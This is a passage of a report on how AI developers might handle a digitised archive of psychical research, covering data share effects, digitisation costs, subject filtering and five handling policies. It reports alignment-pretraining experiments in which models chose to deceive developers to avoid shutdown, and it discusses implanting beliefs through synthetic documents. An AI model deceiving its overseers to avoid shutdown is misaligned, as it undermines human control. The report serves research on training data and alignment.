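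These differences hardly affect average performance. If doubling a corpus reduces a model's prediction error by 5%, adding even 40 million clean tokens to 10 trillion would reduce it by about 0.00003%, far too little for any benchmark to detect.

The archive can have a much larger effect on a narrow subject. Suppose the corpus already has 50 pages about a medium called Mrs Vane, who is invented for this example, and only 10 of the 50 support her claims. The archive adds 950 pages about her, 900 of them by supporters:

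| | Pages about Mrs Vane | Supporting pages | Share supporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus without the archive | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Archive | 950 | 900 | 95% |
| Corpus with the archive | 1,000 | 910 | 91% |

A model might therefore go from doubting Mrs Vane to believing in her, since Jia and colleagues found that the share of supporting documents mattered more than their number. Her 950 pages contain about 380,000 tokens, fewer than the 1 to 5 million at which belief typically appeared in Slocum and colleagues' experiments. The whole archive contains more than that, so a claim found in most of it, such as that apparitions coincide with deaths, could have more effect. Scattering the pages through pretraining might weaken this effect.

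### What digitisation costs

Preparing scanned pages for a model is now cheap. In *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2026) extracted 16.3 billion tokens from 1,473,635 newspaper scans at the Boston Public Library. They cut each scan into separate articles and advertisements before running OCR, which avoids the kind of column error that created "vegetative electron microscopy". They estimate the whole process would cost about $25,000 on rented computers, compared with $250,000 to $800,000 for OCR by the strongest commercial models.

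At $25,000 for the collection, each scan costs about 1.7 cents. At that rate, 100,000 pages would cost about $1,700. The cost could be much lower, because a page in the example contains 400 tokens and a newspaper scan contains about 11,000. It could also be higher if the pages are handwritten or unusually laid out. Cargnelutti and colleagues trained the software that finds the articles on 1,020 scans marked up by hand or with human corrections, and they expect it to perform poorly on newspapers that look very different from those.

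None of this includes photographing the pages, which usually requires far more labour. Newsday describes the Boston library's painstaking work to scan dozens of French-language newspapers from New England, and reports that interest from AI developers helps pay for such projects. Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and the trading firm Jane Street funded the newspaper work. Google began scanning the Harvard books in 2006, long before the release of *Institutional Books 1.0*, which Microsoft and OpenAI supported with unrestricted gifts.

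The terms can matter as much as the price. OpenAI has digitised texts from Oxford's Bodleian Library and used them for training, according to internal documents described in The News International's *Oxford gives OpenAI access to Bodleian Library for AI training* (2026). The university says that the material is modest in scale and out of copyright, that OpenAI's use is not exclusive, and that the library will publish the scans openly. But the announcement of the partnership in March 2025 did not explicitly mention training, and some staff worried about the library's reputation. An archive that wants a say in how developers use its records should settle the terms before scanning starts, because restrictions are difficult to enforce once the scans are openly published.

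The Bodleian Libraries' AI policy (2026) gives priority to the integrity, provenance and long-term value of their collections. Libraries can also train models themselves. The Bodleian's *BodleianLLM* project aims to train open models on cultural heritage data for humanities research.

No one seems to have published the cost of preparing a psychical research or UFO archive for AI training. At an assumed 6,000 pages per metre, the Society for Psychical Research's 160 metres of manuscripts would come to roughly a million pages and 400 million tokens, only about 0.004% of a 10-trillion-token corpus. Much of the cost would come from handling and cataloguing fragile papers and checking who owns the rights to letters whose authors may have died recently.

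### What happens when developers remove a subject

Two experiments show what a model loses when developers remove a subject from its pretraining corpus. Neither concerns fringe material.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to keep models from learning about biological weapons by filtering their training data. They removed every document that contained at least two technical terms from a list they had made, about 8% of the corpus, and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. On a test that scored each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance on questions about related biology. They did about as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

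The filtered models also did not catch up with the unfiltered one after further training on about 300 million tokens of the missing biology papers, more than seven times the size of the example archive. Slocum and colleagues needed only a few million tokens to implant a claim, but their documents repeated that one claim in many forms, while the biology papers contained thousands of separate facts.

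Excluding a unique archive should also leave a model ignorant of its details, since no other text can supply them. The comparison is weaker for belief, because O'Brien and colleagues wanted their models not to know something, whereas a model asked about telepathy should know the evidence and give it the right weight. Filtering by terms such as "medium" and "apparition" would also remove sceptics' rebuttals. A model that has never read about Mrs Vane may still invent an answer about her.

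In a side experiment closer to the case of fringe text, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biology documents with false information and added the results to the training data. This did not reliably reduce the models' knowledge, and their scores on the biology questions often rose. The researchers suspect that the models learned from the documents to recognise likely answers, and that rewriting each document separately did not produce a consistent set of false beliefs.

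In the other experiment, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, changed how much a model read about AI. They then gave it scenarios in which an AI could act as its developers intended or do something harmful, such as deceive them to avoid being shut down. One model trained on a corpus without most discussion of AI. Two others trained on the full corpus plus machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AIs behaving either badly or well. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action before post-training:

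| Training text | Scenarios covered by the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Full corpus | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing the subject. The difference persisted after post-training. When prompted to give helpful, honest and harmless answers, the model trained on good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Adding the good examples also lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

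If the result carries over to fringe material, developers should focus less on deleting telepathy papers and more on adding good explanations of what went wrong in them. The documents about good behaviour often described an AI that considered a harmful action and rejected it. A replication report similarly describes a claim before explaining why it failed.

But the comparison with fringe text is loose. Tice and colleagues measured which action a model would choose, not the probability it assigned to a factual claim. Unlike a paper on telepathy, text about AI describes the role the model later plays. The added documents made up about 1% of the corpus, 2,500 times the example archive's share. Each version was trained only once because pretraining is expensive, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

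### Can bad text help a model recognise it?

There is some evidence that models behave better after training on bad text, at least when later training teaches them what to avoid. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies in which models trained on a corpus with toxic text removed were sometimes easier to manipulate after safety training than models trained with that text included. One explanation is that a model needs some exposure to harmful text to recognise and resist it.

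Tice and colleagues found something similar when they compared four models. Before post-training, the model that had read extra documents about bad behaviour behaved worst. Afterwards, it chose harmful actions less often than the ordinary model, though more often than the model trained on examples of good behaviour. But in some versions that received the bad examples only late in training, the extra misbehaviour survived post-training. If the same is true of fringe material, developers should avoid putting it at the end of training.

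O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile these findings with their own: filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can show without knowing any particular fact. Fringe material involves both. Filtering should keep a model from learning the dates of Mrs Vane's séances, but the model could learn to trust confident reports with weak controls from almost anywhere.

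A model that has never seen parapsychology may be poorly prepared to assess a telepathy paper that a user pastes into a conversation. The filtered biology models answered questions well when the prompt included a passage with the information. A model trained without telepathy papers could likewise repeat a paper's argument without having learned of the failed replications. No one has tested whether training on fringe papers helps a model spot their flaws. Even if it does, a few hundred papers with good criticism would probably help more than another 100,000 pages of uncriticised reports.

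### Five ways to treat the archive

A developer with access to the archive can exclude it entirely, give it less weight, train on it with source labels, rewrite it with attribution, or keep it out of training but let the model search it. The table compares the likely effects, which are mostly inferred because no experiment has compared all five options on the same documents. The costs do not include scanning.

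| Policy | Effect on belief | Historical knowledge | Cost for 100,000 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude | No new false beliefs from the archive, but no new criticism either | None from the archive | Almost nothing |
| Down-weight | Weaker, except perhaps on subjects that only the archive covers | Fewer details | Almost nothing |
| Train with source labels | Probably close to ordinary training | As much as ordinary training | Low if a catalogue exists |
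| Rewrite with attribution | Probably safer, but untested | Who claimed what, without the original wording | Perhaps $600–2,000, plus checking |
| Search only | Little lasting effect, though an answer may repeat what the search finds | Exact documents, when the search finds them | Building and running the search tool |

Excluding an archive is the easiest policy to reverse, because a developer can add it to the next model but may have to retrain a model to remove what it has already learned. Waiting also loses little, because data added late in training can still be effective. When Tice and colleagues added good examples only in the last 1% of base training, their model chose the harmful action 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% when the examples appeared throughout. A developer who has no time to examine an archive should probably leave it out.

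Down-weighting makes each document count for less, for example by including only one page in ten. Its main attraction is that nobody has to judge individual documents, so it suits a mixed archive that nobody has sorted. It is less useful when the archive supplies most of the text on a subject. With one page in ten, Mrs Vane's archive would contribute 95 pages, 90 of them by supporters, and the share of supporting pages in the whole corpus would be

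(10 + 90) ÷ (50 + 95) = 69%

This is lower than 91%, but still far above the original 20%. For a medium who appears only in the archive, the share would not change, although the model might not learn much about her from fewer pages.

Labeling sources instead of removing them keeps the whole archive and lets later developers choose what to use. For practical reasons, Lowry-Duda and colleagues did this with the Harvard books, marking duplicate paragraphs, languages, and sections such as indexes instead of deleting them. The original OCR text is also still available. Anyone who wants only English prose can extract it, and a historian can keep the footnotes. For a fringe archive, the labels could come from its provenance records. The experiments on labels and warnings suggest that they would do little to prevent a model from learning false beliefs during training, but a developer would need them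 for any of the other policies.

Rewriting with attribution makes the training text true, as it did for Mrs Hale's séance. Rewriting 40 million tokens would cost $600 to $2,000 at the prices Cargnelutti and colleagues assume for the strongest models, $15 to $50 per million output tokens. Checking one page in a hundred, at five minutes per page, would take a person about 83 hours. A rewriting model could introduce modern ideas or hide contradictions in a witness's story, so this check matters, and each new version should link to the original.

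Search lets the model read the exact document along with its provenance record and any later findings. If an investigator discovers next year that Mrs Vane's brother was lifting her séance table, an archivist can add this to the record the same day, whereas a model trained on the archive would need an update. The biology experiment suggests that a model can make good use of a passage on a subject that wasn't in its training data.

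Libraries are already building tools of this kind. *Northeastern Library, Partners Receive Grant to Deliver AI-Enabled Access to Digital Books* (Vautour, 2026) announces a five-year, $5 million project to improve search and other noncommercial AI access to 19 million volumes held by HathiTrust, a library partnership. That is about 26 cents per volume, though the project also covers text for research and specialised language models. A small archive would pay more per item.

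The Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library's *The Living Library* (2026) describes a smaller system that answers plain-language questions with real documents. The library gives no total cost and notes that Microsoft donated much of the work. It also built a talking avatar of Roosevelt, but advises other institutions that they can stop at the search tool. Its most serious concern is attributing invented words to a real person. This concern is an even stronger reason to build only the search tool for an archive full of messages supposedly dictated by the dead.

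Many models accept claims in a prompt document too readily, so the search tool should return every document with its provenance record and any criticism of it that the archive holds. Search cannot help a user whose model has no access to the tool.

A developer can set different policies for different parts of the archive. Investigators' reports are the best candidates for training because they contain a claim, the tests of it and often an ordinary explanation. Discredited science is also suitable if its refutation accompanies it. Witnesses' letters are better kept out of training and made available through search, where a reader can see the original and the model does not have to reproduce the attribution from its training.
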